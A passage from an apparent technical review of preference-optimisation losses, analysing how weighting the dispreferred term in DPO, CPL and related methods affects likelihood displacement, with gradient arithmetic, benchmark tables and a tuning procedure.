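Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, derive the same range for a much wider class of losses and call it the disentanglement band. They start from the fact that the gradient of any loss built from log π(y+) and log π(y-) is a combination of g+ and g-, so the loss determines only the two coefficients. They state the band for the ratio of the coefficient on g+ to the coefficient on g-, which is 1/λ for a weight λ inside the sigmoid. For the pair above, the band runs from 1.5 to 2.67.

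On a logarithmic scale, the width of the band is twice the absolute logarithm of the cosine between the two gradients. The cosine here is 0.75, so the band is 0.58 wide. The band narrows as the gradients align, and once they are parallel, no weight can raise one output while lowering the other. Chen and colleagues show that the point farthest from both edges is the ratio of the gradient norms, which in this example is λ = ‖g+‖ / ‖g-‖ = 0.5.

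The band does not always lie below λ = 1. It includes λ = 1 for pairs where standard DPO already makes the preferred output more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. When standard DPO makes both outputs more likely, the whole band lies above 1, and reducing λ moves training further from it.

The position of the band differs between pairs and shifts during training, so no fixed λ can stay inside it for a whole dataset. Chen and colleagues therefore rescale the two gradients as training proceeds. They intend their analysis to indicate the direction of the drift, not to predict exact trajectories. They also accept that making the preferred output more likely and the dispreferred one less likely is not always best. This fits the SSFO results, where models improved as both answers became less likely.

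Measuring the band for a sample of pairs takes fairly little compute. On Mistral-7B, Chen and colleagues found that gradients from the output layer alone gave a band similar in width and trend to the one from all the parameters.

### What DPO-Shift gains and gives up

Yang and colleagues analyse the same first-order effects by comparing one weighted step with one standard DPO step from the same parameters. Their theorem has two parts:

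difference in log π(y+) = (1 − λ) · u1

difference in ranking accuracy = (1 − λ) · u2

Here u1 is the average over pairs of a positive factor times ⟨g+, g-⟩, and u2 is the average of another positive factor times (⟨g+, g-⟩ − ‖g-‖²). The second line uses a smoothed version of the share of pairs with a positive standard margin. If u1 is positive and u2 is negative, a smaller λ leaves the preferred outputs more likely than DPO would, but the model ranks fewer pairs correctly.

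They measured both quantities on UltraFeedback's test set, using Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning. The average u1 was 4.84 × 10^8 and the average u2 was −4.28 × 10^9. A few pairs with enormous gradients may dominate these averages, so the shares of pairs are more informative. The overlap was positive in 71.4% of pairs and smaller than ‖g-‖² in 81.7%.

The trade-off therefore exists for most pairs. But in more than a quarter of all pairs the overlap was not positive, so a smaller weight does not help the preferred output. In the toy model with free logits, for example, probabilities of (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) give an overlap of −0.44, because lowering the dispreferred output frees probability for the preferred one. A unit step raises the preferred log-probability by 0.70 at λ = 1 and by 0.48 at λ = 0.5.

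Yang and colleagues warn against using a weight above 1 unless the overlap is negative in the overwhelming majority of pairs. When they trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with λ = 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text. A possible reason is that the coefficient on log π(y+) in the rearranged margin is then −0.05, so lowering the log-probabilities of both outputs by the same amount reduces the loss, and this can continue indefinitely. SSFO used weights above 1 without such a collapse, but on only about 800 pairs.

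The theorem's proof wrongly uses the same sigmoid factor for the weighted step and the DPO step, which matters later in training. DPO's factor is σ(−m), where m is the standard margin, but the weighted loss has its own margin. The two factors are equal when the dispreferred log-ratio is zero, as it is before the first update. Once the dispreferred output has become less likely, the weighted margin is smaller and its factor larger, so the weighted loss keeps changing the model after DPO has almost stopped.

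This can reverse the first result. Take the pair with squared norms of 1 and 4 and an overlap of 1.5. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has lowered the preferred log-ratio to −10 and the dispreferred one to −50.

| | Standard DPO | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Sigmoid factor | 0.018 | 0.047 |
| Change in preferred per unit of push | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| Change in preferred for this step | −0.0090 | −0.0095 |

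The theorem predicts that the preferred output's log-probability will fall less under the weighted loss, but in this single step it falls slightly more. Over a whole run, the smaller weight still does better. If the norms and the overlap stayed constant, reaching a margin of 4.6 from the start of training would lower the preferred output's log-probability by 11.5 nats under DPO and by 7.9 nats at λ = 0.8. The weighted run would need about 70% more total push.

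### Inside the sigmoid, outside it, or on the gradient only

CPL(λ) and DPO-Shift put the weight on the dispreferred term inside the sigmoid. This changes how strongly training raises the preferred output's log-probability relative to how strongly it lowers the dispreferred output's. It also changes the point at which both gradients shrink. The weight is constant, so every nat by which the dispreferred output's log-probability falls adds the same amount to the margin.

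A loss can instead give each output its own term and weight the terms separately. Chen and colleagues include KTO in this group, a method that can learn from outputs labelled individually as good or bad. From the gradient coefficients they list for it, and with the preferred weight set to 1, the loss for a pair is

L = −σ(ρ(y+)) + λ · σ(ρ(y-))

Here the second term starts at λ/2 and cannot fall below zero, so suppressing the dispreferred output can lower it by at most λ/2. With policy A as the reference policy, moving to policy B makes the preferred output less likely and raises the first term by 0.4375. If λ is below 0.875, no amount of suppression can make up for that drop in the preferred output's probability. With a weight inside the sigmoid, enough suppression can make up for it at any positive weight.

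The preferred term is bounded too, which is a weakness. If the preferred log-ratio has already dropped to −5, the slope of its term is about 3% of what it was at the start, so little pulls the output back up. Another loss in the same group, which the paper calls DIL-BCE, avoids this by using a log-sigmoid for each output:

L = −log σ(ρ(y+)) − log σ(−ρ(y-))

The first term keeps growing as the preferred output becomes less likely, while the second cannot fall below zero. With equal weights, policy A has a loss of 1.386 and policy B a loss of 2.776. In Chen and colleagues' runs, this loss stayed inside the disentanglement band. However, separate terms do not guarantee this, since DDRO, a third loss of this kind, left the band on Pythia-2.8B.

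The weight can also act on the gradient alone. In training code, a stop-gradient operator, written sg, keeps a number's value but treats it as a constant when computing derivatives. One replaces the dispreferred log-probability with

λ · log π(y-) + (1 − λ) · sg(log π(y-))

This expression still equals log π(y-), so the loss and the sigmoid factor are the same as in DPO. Only the gradient for the dispreferred output shrinks, because it is multiplied by λ. Chen and colleagues use this technique to rescale the gradients for both the preferred and dispreferred outputs.

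With gradient-only weighting, the logged loss remains comparable with that of a standard DPO run, and the pushes fade at the same gap. DPO-Shift's theorem also holds for a single pair, because both steps share one sigmoid factor. But the updates no longer follow the gradient of any function of the two log-probabilities, so there is no weighted loss for them to minimise. The exchange rate therefore does not apply, and only the step-by-step analysis is valid.

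| Place of the weight | Ratio of the two pushes | What makes the push on y- fade |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the sigmoid | 1 to λ | A large weighted margin |
| Outside, as in KTO | Varies with both log-ratios | A low log-ratio for y- alone |
| On the gradient only | 1 to λ | A large standard margin |

### The same weight without a reference policy

The margin starts at zero and the sigmoid factor at 0.5 for any weight λ when the loss uses a reference policy. A loss without a reference policy has the full log-probabilities in its margin, so λ changes the margin from the first step.

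Suppose the preferred and dispreferred outputs both have a log-probability of −300, and the coefficient α is 0.1. The starting margin is then −30 · (1 − λ):

| λ | Starting margin | Sigmoid factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | −0.3 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | −3 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | −15 | Almost exactly 1 |

At λ = 0.5, if the preferred output's log-probability stayed at −300, the dispreferred output's would have to fall to −600 before the margin reached zero. For most of that fall, the loss pushes at nearly full strength on every pair, including those the policy already ranks correctly. It acts almost like a weighted version of the unlikelihood baseline that Rafailov and colleagues tested, which had no sigmoid factor to shrink its updates.

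Longer sequences make this worse, because the starting margin grows in proportion to length. A 30-token answer at −1 nat per token would start at −1.5 instead of −15. Lowering α, shortening the segments or dividing each log-probability by its length would all reduce the effect. A value of λ that works in DPO-Shift is not a good guide to the value for CPL without a reference policy.

For continuous actions, a weight below 1 can make the margin depend on the units of measurement. Recording a robot's movements in centimetres instead of metres divides the probability density by 100 in every dimension, which lowers the log-density by 4.6 nats per dimension at every step. When the two segments have the same length, this shift cancels at λ = 1, or at any λ if the loss uses log-ratios. In CPL(λ) without a reference policy, a fraction 1 − λ of the shift remains in the margin. A narrow policy can also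 have densities above 1, and so positive log-densities. With a weight below 1, training then starts with a positive margin, which weakens the updates from the first step.

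## Choosing a fixed weight

A dispreferred weight of 0.5 works for CPL in robot control. In language models trained with DPO-Shift, the same weight gave clearly worse answers than standard DPO, and only weights of about 0.8 or more performed about as well. There is a theoretical reason to expect such a difference. With a weight of λ = 0.9, a Gaussian policy still has its optimum far beyond the preferred action, whereas in a language model a small reduction in the weight can reverse the direction of a training step.

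### Robot control

An and colleagues varied λ for DPPO on hopper-medium-replay, a dataset from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded behaviour for simulated robots. The hopper is a one-legged robot that must move forward without falling. The dataset came with 500 human comparisons of 100-step segments. The team trained a classifier on these comparisons, used it to label many more pairs, and trained the policy on those labels for a million updates.

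They found that the weight was crucial for good performance but that its exact value mattered little. Both findings make sense if performance drops near λ = 1 and is roughly flat below it. The theory predicts this flat range, because in DPPO the best policy for two actions in the same state chooses the preferred action at any weight below 1.

Hejna and colleagues ran the equivalent test for CPL on Drawer Open, a task from the MetaWorld robotics benchmark, varying the temperature α as well as λ. CPL generally did well across the values they tried, but they concluded that more tuning, especially of λ, would have improved it. They still used λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1 for all six MetaWorld tasks.

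CPL should be more sensitive to the weight than DPPO. CPL's MetaWorld policies are Gaussians of fixed width, and in the one-dimensional example the best mean moves from −0.33 at λ = 0.25 to −3 at λ = 0.75. However, both actions in that example are taken in the same state, while two robot segments seldom share states.

Another calculation is better suited to their denser datasets, in which each segment appears in many comparisons. Suppose a segment wins w comparisons and loses l, and every pair has the same sigmoid factor. Training pulls the policy towards the segment with strength w and pushes it away with strength λ · l. The pull is stronger if the segment wins more than λ / (1 + λ) of its comparisons. The threshold is 50% at λ = 1, 33% at λ = 0.5 and 20% at λ = 0.25. A smaller weight therefore makes the policy imitate more of the dataset, which helps only if the middling segments are worth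 imitating.

Without a reference policy, a weight of 0.5 can also give every pair a large negative starting margin, such as the −15 in the earlier example of 300-token answers. The MetaWorld runs probably avoided this. Hejna and colleagues defined the log-probability as the negative squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one, leaving out the Gaussian's constant. MetaWorld actions have four dimensions, and the recorded actions included random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, so a policy that predicted everything except the noise would have a squared error of about 0.36 per step, or 23 over a 64-step segment. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the margin would then start near −1.2.

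### Alternatives to the weight in CPL

Hejna and colleagues compared the weight with two other ways of keeping the policy close to its data. CPL (BC) has no weight and adds a term that rewards imitating the recorded actions. CPL (KL) uses a reference policy, and they ran it at λ = 0.75. They chose the plain weighted version because it performed best in their experiments.

This is only modest evidence that the weight works better than its rivals. CPL (KL) also has a weight, so the comparison does not show whether a reference policy could replace one. The only coefficient listed for the imitation term in CPL (BC) is 1, and a better-tuned one might have closed the gap. All these MetaWorld policies also began with a long period of pure imitation (200,000 of 500,000 training steps for policies that did not work from images), which puts the policy near the data whatever the weight.

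For language models, An and colleagues dropped the weight altogether. They fine-tuned OPT-1.3B, a small model, on pairs of its own answers. A classifier chose the better answer in each pair, and the loss included a KL penalty. They reasoned that the penalty already kept the model from drifting. This is plausible because the model generated new answers throughout training, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters preferred the tuned model's answer to the original's on 69.7% of 300 prompts, compared with 66.7% for a model trained by conventional reinforcement learning. That difference is only nine prompts, and they did not test a smaller weight for comparison.

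### The same benchmark in two papers

Hejna and colleagues also ran CPL on D4RL using the DPPO code, keeping its preference classifier and replacing its loss. They set λ to 0.5 and α to 0.2. This partly tests whether the weighted approach works with another group's code. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. The comparison method is Preference Transformer, which learns a reward before training the policy.

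| Dataset | DPPO | CPL, λ = 0.5 | Preference Transformer, run by An and colleagues | Preference Transformer, run by Hejna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 73.2 | 72.4 | 59.7 | 78.9 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 107.2 | 109.1 | 67.8 | 86.7 |
| walker-medium-replay | 50.9 | 48.3 | 43.3 | 76.6 |
| walker-medium-expert | 108.6 | 109.2 | 109.8 | 110.2 |

DPPO and CPL score within three points of each other on every dataset. But the rival method's score on walker-medium-replay differs by 33 points between the two papers, enough to change which method wins. Hejna and colleagues report the peak of the average learning curve, which assumes that one can stop training at the right moment. On walker-medium-replay, An and colleagues used only 100 of the 500 available human labels. Differences like these can easily exceed the effect of a weight. The main results also don't isolate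 λ, so the direct evidence in robotics comes from one single-task ablation in each paper.

In a later paper, *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) start from CPL with a reference policy and weight the two segments equally. They add a separate safety term that weights safe and unsafe segments differently, according to how many of each the dataset contains. λ cannot be set from counts in this way, because every comparison has exactly one preferred and one dispreferred output.

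### DPO-Shift in language models

Yang and colleagues tested many more weights. They started with supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B and trained them on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Capybara, for one epoch each. They tried fixed weights from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of about 0.05, then 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 to see what happens close to the standard loss.

On held-out pairs, smaller weights left the preferred answers more probable but lowered preference accuracy. For Llama on UltraFeedback, weights of 0.9 and 0.95 gave almost the same accuracy as DPO, with more probable preferred answers. Even at 0.99, the preferred log-probabilities were visibly higher and accuracy hardly changed.

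A 1% change in the weight can have a visible effect because the upward and downward pushes on the preferred answer nearly cancel when the two answers are similar. If the squared norm of the preferred answer's gradient is 1 and its overlap with the dispreferred answer's gradient is 1.005, the preferred log-probability changes by −0.005 per unit step at λ = 1 and by +0.005 at λ = 0.99. Small differences like this can add up over thousands of steps.

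The paper also reports perplexity on the preferred test answers, which is lower when the model gives the text a higher probability. It was 19.0 for DPO and 4.5 for DPO-Shift at λ = 0.95. These correspond to average token probabilities of roughly 5% and 22%, or a log-likelihood difference of about 430 nats over a 300-token answer. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign of DPO-Shift's potential advantage, but perplexity on preferred answers measures the likelihood that the weight is meant to protect and is limited evidence about the answers the model would write itself.

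Their gradient measurements show why one weight suits some pairs better than others. The overlap was positive for 71.4% of the pairs, and a smaller weight narrows the gap for 81.7%. (An appendix gives the second figure the opposite sign, but this looks like a slip, since accuracy fell as the weight did.) Every pair with a negative overlap is among the 81.7%, so the two figures divide the pairs into three groups:

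| Share of pairs | Effect of a smaller weight on the preferred output | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 53.1% | More likely than under DPO | Narrower |
| 18.3% | More likely than under DPO | Wider |
| 28.6% | Less likely than under DPO | Narrower |

For just over half the pairs, a smaller weight involves the trade-off that Yang and colleagues describe, and for more than a quarter it makes both quantities worse. These are first-order effects of a step on one pair at the start of training, and the shares may change later in training.

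### MT-Bench scores

Yang and colleagues tested the answer quality of the models trained on UltraFeedback using MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, with GPT-4o scoring the answers out of 10. Besides fixed weights, they tried schedules that steadily raised the weight to 1 or lowered it from 1 during training.

| Weight | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.64 | 5.88 |
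| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.6 | 6.17 | 6.33 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.75 | 6.44 | 6.70 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.85 | 6.64 | 6.78 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| Rising from 0.75 | 6.59 | 6.78 |
| Rising from 0.85 | 6.43 | 6.81 |
| Rising from 0.95 | 6.52 | 7.04 |
| Falling to 0.75 | 6.61 | 6.74 |
| Falling to 0.85 | 6.48 | 6.91 |
| Falling to 0.95 | 6.61 | 6.94 |

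At a weight of 0.5, Llama scored 0.4 points lower than with DPO, and Qwen scored 0.7 points lower. Scores mostly improved as the weight rose to 0.8, but showed no clear pattern above 0.8. Fixed weights of 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9 beat DPO for Llama, but no fixed weight beat it for Qwen.

Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO-Shift can outperform DPO. Their MT-Bench evidence for this is weak because they compare a single DPO score with the best of many settings. The ten settings with an average weight of at least 0.8 (four fixed weights and six schedules) had a mean score of 6.58 for Llama and 6.85 for Qwen, which is slightly better than DPO for one model and slightly worse for the other.

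Within each model, those ten scores had a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the scores differed only by chance, the best would be expected to beat the average of the ten by about 0.15. The actual leads were 0.16 and 0.20. The paper reports no repeat runs with different random seeds, which could have shown whether any weight above 0.8 is better than its neighbours.

At a weight of 0.95, perplexity was less than a quarter of DPO's, but neither model scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench. In this experiment, preventing a very large fall in the likelihood of preferred answers did not measurably improve quality.

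One possible reason is that judges often favour long answers. Yang and colleagues noticed that DPO produced longer and less meaningful responses than DPO-Shift, so this bias could have hidden a real improvement. They do not report answer lengths or length-adjusted scores, which would help to test this explanation.

### Rising and falling schedules

A rising schedule protects the preferred answer most at the start of training, and a falling one protects it most at the end. On MT-Bench, the direction of the schedule made no clear difference. The rising schedules averaged 6.51 for Llama and 6.88 for Qwen, and the falling ones averaged 6.57 and 6.86.

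Yang and colleagues report that a schedule falling from 1 to 0.75 balanced likelihood and accuracy better than a fixed weight of 0.75. But the schedule's average weight is 0.875, so fixed weights of 0.85 and 0.9 are a fairer comparison. On MT-Bench, those weights scored slightly higher than the schedule for Llama and about the same for Qwen. There is little reason so far to prefer a schedule to a fixed weight equal to its average.

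A falling schedule also increases the gradient on pairs that the model had already nearly fitted. For the earlier pair with log-ratios of −10 and −50, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 raises the sigmoid factor from 0.018 to 0.060 without any change in the model. The schedule is therefore likely to raise the loss late in the run, and this rise is not a sign that the model has become worse.

### Win rates against DPO

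Yang and colleagues report that DPO-Shift consistently beat DPO when the weight was fairly close to 1. They used a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B to judge the two methods' answers to questions from UltraFeedback's test set and 2,000 questions from Capybara.

This test favours DPO-Shift by design. The judge was given a reference answer from the dataset and asked to consider which response was closer to it in meaning, which gives an advantage to a model that still assigns high probability to the dataset's answers. The judge was also told to ignore length, so the result is less open to the objection about length than the MT-Bench scores are. The prompt put the compared model's answer first and the baseline's second. Judge models can favour one position, and the paper does not mention swapping the order.

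Yang and colleagues did not compare DPO-Shift with other variants of DPO, partly because of the cost. They also report no runs that vary β or stop DPO earlier, either of which might have reduced displacement with as little loss of accuracy. Their results show that a weight slightly below 1 makes preferred answers more likely with little loss of accuracy, but it is much less certain whether it improves a well-tuned DPO run.

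### A tuning procedure

These starting points follow from the experiments, except for the last row, which comes from arithmetic on the starting margin:

| Setting | Weights to try first |
|---|---|
| Language model with a reference policy | 0.95, then 0.9 and 0.8 |
| Gaussian robot policy without a reference policy | 0.5, then 0.25 and 0.75 |
| Gaussian robot policy with a reference policy | 0.75 |
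| Long text without a reference policy | 1 − 1 / (α · S), where S is the typical size of an output's log-probability |

1. Run λ = 1 first, with two or three random seeds if possible. If the preferred outputs lose likelihood but the samples are good, keep the standard loss.
2. Before lowering the weight, measure the gradient overlap on a few hundred pairs. If it is negative for most of them, a smaller weight will probably make matters worse, and a different remedy is needed.
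3. Train with the first weight in the table and log the same measures as for the first run. The weighted loss is no use for comparing runs, because its value depends on λ.
4. Lower the weight if the preferred log-ratios are still falling and the samples are worse than the reference policy's. In a language model, steps of 0.05 are small enough.
5. Raise the weight if preference accuracy drops noticeably below the λ = 1 run, or if the dispreferred outputs become more likely and their faults appear in the samples.
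6. Compare the best checkpoint from each run, since a smaller weight can need more training to reach the same margin. Choose the weight on one set of prompts and measure the final result on another, so that a lucky score does not decide both.

For robot policies, these comparisons are reliable only with enough test episodes. At a success rate of 50%, 25 episodes give a standard error of 10 percentage points, and 200 episodes reduce it to 3.5. Hejna and colleagues reached 200 by averaging results over eight neighbouring checkpoints, with 25 episodes each.

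### After a change in β or output length

With a reference policy, a lower β makes the two pushes last longer. The preferred output that lost 7.9 nats at λ = 0.8 and β = 0.1 in the earlier example would lose 15.9 at β = 0.05. A developer who lowers β should therefore check whether the old weight still protects the preferred outputs. With a higher β, a weight closer to 1 may be enough.

Length also matters with a reference policy. The 46-nat gap that nearly stops the updates at β = 0.1 is 0.15 nats per token over 300 tokens, but 1.5 nats per token over 30. Short answers can therefore drift much further per token before the updates fade, so a weight tuned on long answers needs to be checked on short ones.

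Without a reference policy, the weight itself has to change with length. The formula in the table sets the starting margin at −1, which keeps the sigmoid factor at a moderate 0.73. With α = 0.1 and an average of −1 nat per token, it gives these weights:

| Answer length in tokens | Weight |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

Doubling α has the same effect on the formula as doubling the length, so no single weight gives a moderate starting margin for a dataset that mixes 30-token and 1,000-token answers. If a developer divides by length to avoid this, α has to be larger to compensate.

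## Weights that vary by pair, training step or token

A constant weight can help one pair and harm another in the same batch. The earlier pair, with squared gradient norms of 1 and 4 and a gradient overlap of 1.5, needs a weight between 0.375 and 0.667 for its preferred output to become more likely and its dispreferred output less likely. A second pair, with both squared norms at 1 and an overlap of 0.8, needs a weight between 0.8 and 1.25. No constant weight falls within both ranges. At λ = 0.5, the second pair's dispreferred output becomes more likely, and at λ = 0.9, the first pair's preferred output becomes less likely.

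The best weight for a pair also changes as the model learns, and a preset schedule cannot track these changes because it adjusts the weight for every pair at once. A single answer may contain one wrong word among fifty correct ones. Four methods from 2026 therefore calculate the weight from the training data or the model's current state. ACPO uses the margin, Gate-DPO uses the probability of the dispreferred output, reward calibration uses the sizes of the two gradients, and GAW-PO uses the gradients of individual tokens.

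### A weight that aims for a target margin

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, work on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They argue that displacement is especially harmful there, because a model that loses confidence in correct descriptions of an image falls back on what texts usually say. Their method, asymmetric constrained preference optimisation (ACPO), gives each pair a target margin T that grows with the number of tokens in the two answers:

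T = δ · (|y+| + |y-|), with δ = 0.1

It then solves for the weight that would make the weighted margin equal to the target:

λ = [β · ρ(y+) − T] / [β · ρ(y-)]

The training code recalculates λ for each batch, clamps it to the range from 0 to 1, and blocks gradients through it. When λ is between these limits, the weighted margin equals T by construction, so without the blocking the gradients would cancel and the model would learn nothing from the pair.

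For two ten-token answers, the target is 2. Here are four invented states of such a pair, with each log-ratio already multiplied by β:

| Preferred | Dispreferred | λ before clamping | λ after clamping | Sigmoid factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.18 |
| +0.5 | −3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| +2.2 | −3.0 | −0.07 | 0 | 0.10 |
| +0.5 | +0.5 | −3.0 | 0 | 0.38 |

In the first row, the ordinary margin is 1.5, which is below the target, and the upper limit stops ACPO from pushing the dispreferred output down harder than DPO would. In the second row, the pair has passed the target and the weight drops. In the third, the preferred output alone reaches the target, and the lower limit prevents a negative weight, which would reward the dispreferred output. Huang and colleagues explain these three cases. In the fourth row, the dispreferred output has become more likely than it was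 under the reference policy, which is when one would most want to push it down, yet the formula gives it no weight.

Long answers cause another difficulty because the target grows with length. For two 150-token answers the target is 30, and at a margin of 30 the sigmoid factor is about 10^−13, so the weight starts to fall only after training on that pair has practically stopped. Huang and colleagues describe δ = 0.1 as a gain of 0.1 nats per token, but their formula applies it to log-ratios already multiplied by β = 0.1, so the required gain is a full nat per token. In their experiments they also narrowed the limits to 0.3 and 0.95. A long pair would then keep a weight of 0.95 for nearly all of its useful training, as in DPO-Shift, as long as its dispreferred output stays below its reference probability.

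They trained two InternVL3 models, with 14 and 8 billion parameters, for one epoch on about 320,000 proprietary pairs. These are the approximate final rewards, meaning β times the log-ratio, that they report in comparing ACPO with DPO:

| | Preferred reward | Dispreferred reward | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +2 | −25 | 27 |
| ACPO | +10 | −20 | 30 |

Under DPO, the preferred reward rose early, then dropped after about 1,000 steps and lost most of its gain. It still ended above zero, with the preferred answers roughly 20 nats more likely than under the reference policy, compared with 100 nats for ACPO. This decline was milder than the falls below the reference seen in other experiments. DPO-Shift with a constant weight of 0.95 levelled off at about half of ACPO's gain, with a similar margin.

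The clearest test of quality is POPE, which checks whether a model claims to see objects that are not in the image:

| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO-Shift, λ = 0.95 | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 88.48 | 86.89 | 89.00 | 89.22 |
| 8 billion parameters | 88.80 | 86.85 | 86.87 | 89.32 |

The constant weight did almost as well as ACPO on the larger model and no better than DPO on the smaller one. Huang and colleagues tried no other constant. When they replaced the length-based target with a fixed one, the larger model's POPE score fell to 88.51, and its score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, fell from 0.830 to 0.808. They also had Gemini compare answers from the different models. Gemini preferred ACPO's answers, but its instructions rewarded closeness to the dataset's preferred answer, and DPO-Shift's win rates have the same bias.

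### A gate on improbable outputs

*Gradient-Gated DPO* starts from the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an already unlikely output moves probability to whatever the model likes best. Its method, Gate-DPO, reduces the weight as the dispreferred output becomes improbable:

λ = σ( 50 · (s − s0) )

In the first version, s is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the dispreferred answer and the threshold s0 is 0.10. In the second, s is the tenth percentile of those probabilities, which picks up a few very unlikely tokens that an average would hide, and s0 is 0.005. Either way, the whole answer gets one weight. For the first version:

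| Average log-probability per token | Geometric mean probability | λ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Because a probability cannot be negative, the gate's weight cannot fall below 0.007 in the first version or 0.44 in the second. The gate is also inside the sigmoid, so it slows the margin's growth and prolongs the push on the preferred output, as a small constant weight does.

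The main experiment trained Pythia-410M for five epochs on about 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. The table shows how much log-probabilities changed from the reference policy, including those of unrelated and scrambled text. Cal-DPO is an alternative loss that pulls each log-ratio towards a fixed target.

| Method | Preferred | Unrelated text | Gap between preferred and dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 | +14.45 |
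| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.07 | +14.81 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −3.02 | +7.77 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | +1.17 | −1.42 | +8.48 |
| Gate-DPO, tenth percentile | +1.30 | −3.86 | +8.90 |

Gate-DPO made preferred answers more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The thresholds were the same in every combination, although they are the settings that matter most. On Pythia-410M, the log-probability of preferred answers was still rising at the highest threshold tested, 0.20, so the default of 0.10 is a compromise. Changing the steepness from 50 to anything between 10 and 90 made little difference.

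It is less clear that the gain comes from adapting the weight to each pair. The natural control would be a constant weight of 0.65, because the average gate was between about 0.6 and 0.7 in separate runs that varied the threshold. The DPO-Shift run is not that control, because its weight followed a schedule and was probably near 1 for much of the run, given how close its results are to DPO's.

In some runs the dispreferred output became more likely. On HH-RLHF, its log-probability in LLaMA-7B changed by −0.88 under DPO and by +0.08 with the tenth-percentile gate. When supervised fine-tuning on both answers came first, the changes were +0.15 and +2.17. This can happen when the two gradients overlap, because the gate weakens the push down on the dispreferred output but not the pull up from the preferred one. At the tenth-percentile gate's minimum of 0.44, this requires an overlap greater than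 44% of the dispreferred gradient's squared norm. LLaMA-7B had hardly any displacement to correct in this setting (its preferred answers lost 0.06 nats under DPO), so the gate suppressed dispreferred answers less for little benefit.

A more basic limitation is that the gate responds to low probability, not to similarity between the two answers. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, the model had written both answers itself, so the gate would have started close to 1 despite the severe displacement. The gate should work better on dispreferred answers from people or other models, which tend to be less probable.

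The evidence that gating improves the answers themselves is weak. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 judged 30 prompts twice for each comparison and preferred the gated model in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. Neither figure corresponds to a whole number of wins out of 60. Both judges chose whichever answer was closer in meaning to a reference. At this scale of training, both DPO and Gate-DPO also often produced text that kept repeating itself. In one sample, the DPO model described the sea as "flat" more than fifty times in a row, and the judge still preferred it to the gated model's answer.

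### Rescaling both gradients

Neither the margin nor the probability of an output shows directly whether the next step will lower the preferred output. The gradients do. Chen and colleagues, who derived the disentanglement band, use them in a method called reward calibration. The centre of the band is where the two gradients, after weighting, have equal norms. To get there, the method multiplies the preferred gradient by a factor k and divides the dispreferred one by the same factor. For DPO,

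k = √( ‖g-‖ / ‖g+‖ )

The pair with squared norms of 1 and 4 has gradient norms of 1 and 2, so k is 1.41. The preferred log-probability then changes by 1.41 × 1 − 0.71 × 1.5 = +0.35 per unit step, and the dispreferred one by 1.41 × 1.5 − 0.71 × 4 = −0.71. A plain weight of 0.5 gives the same ratio of pushes but smaller changes, +0.25 and −0.50, because it weakens the push on the dispreferred output without strengthening the push on the preferred one. If the preferred output has the larger gradient, k is below 1 and the method pushes the dispreferred output harder than DPO would.

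Reward calibration uses the stop-gradient trick from the earlier comparison of weight positions, so the loss keeps its value and only the gradients change. Computing full gradient norms for each answer would take a lot of computation, so Chen and colleagues use gradients from the output layer alone, or from the last adapter modules when only small added matrices are being trained. Norms from single pairs are noisy, so the researchers keep a running average of the ratio on a logarithmic scale. The correction is therefore based on the typical pair at each stage of training, and an unusual pair can still fall outside its own band. The speed at which the average moves made little difference on Pythia-2.8B, where momentum settings from 0.5 to 0.999 all gave average benchmark scores between 28.4 and 29.0, compared with 26.9 without calibration.

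The largest reported gains are on Mistral-7B, and they need a closer look:

| Mistral-7B | MMLU-Pro | BBH | ARC | GSM8K | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.66 | 29.12 | 22.70 | 37.60 | 24.26 |
| DPO, calibrated | 30.31 | 44.83 | 60.92 | 38.21 | 36.44 |
| DDRO | 11.66 | 29.12 | 22.70 | 0.00 | 16.53 |
| DDRO, calibrated | 30.26 | 44.78 | 60.84 | 38.13 | 36.34 |

DPO and DDRO, two different losses, produced identical scores on three tests. Those scores are at about chance level on the multiple-choice tests MMLU-Pro and ARC, yet the DPO model solved as many GSM8K maths problems as the models with normal scores. This looks more like a failed run or evaluation than ordinary displacement. All the other Mistral runs, calibrated or not, averaged between 35.9 and 36.4, and calibrating the remaining five losses changed their averages by −0.05 to +0.39. On Qwen2.5-7B, the changes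 ranged from −0.05 to +1.33.

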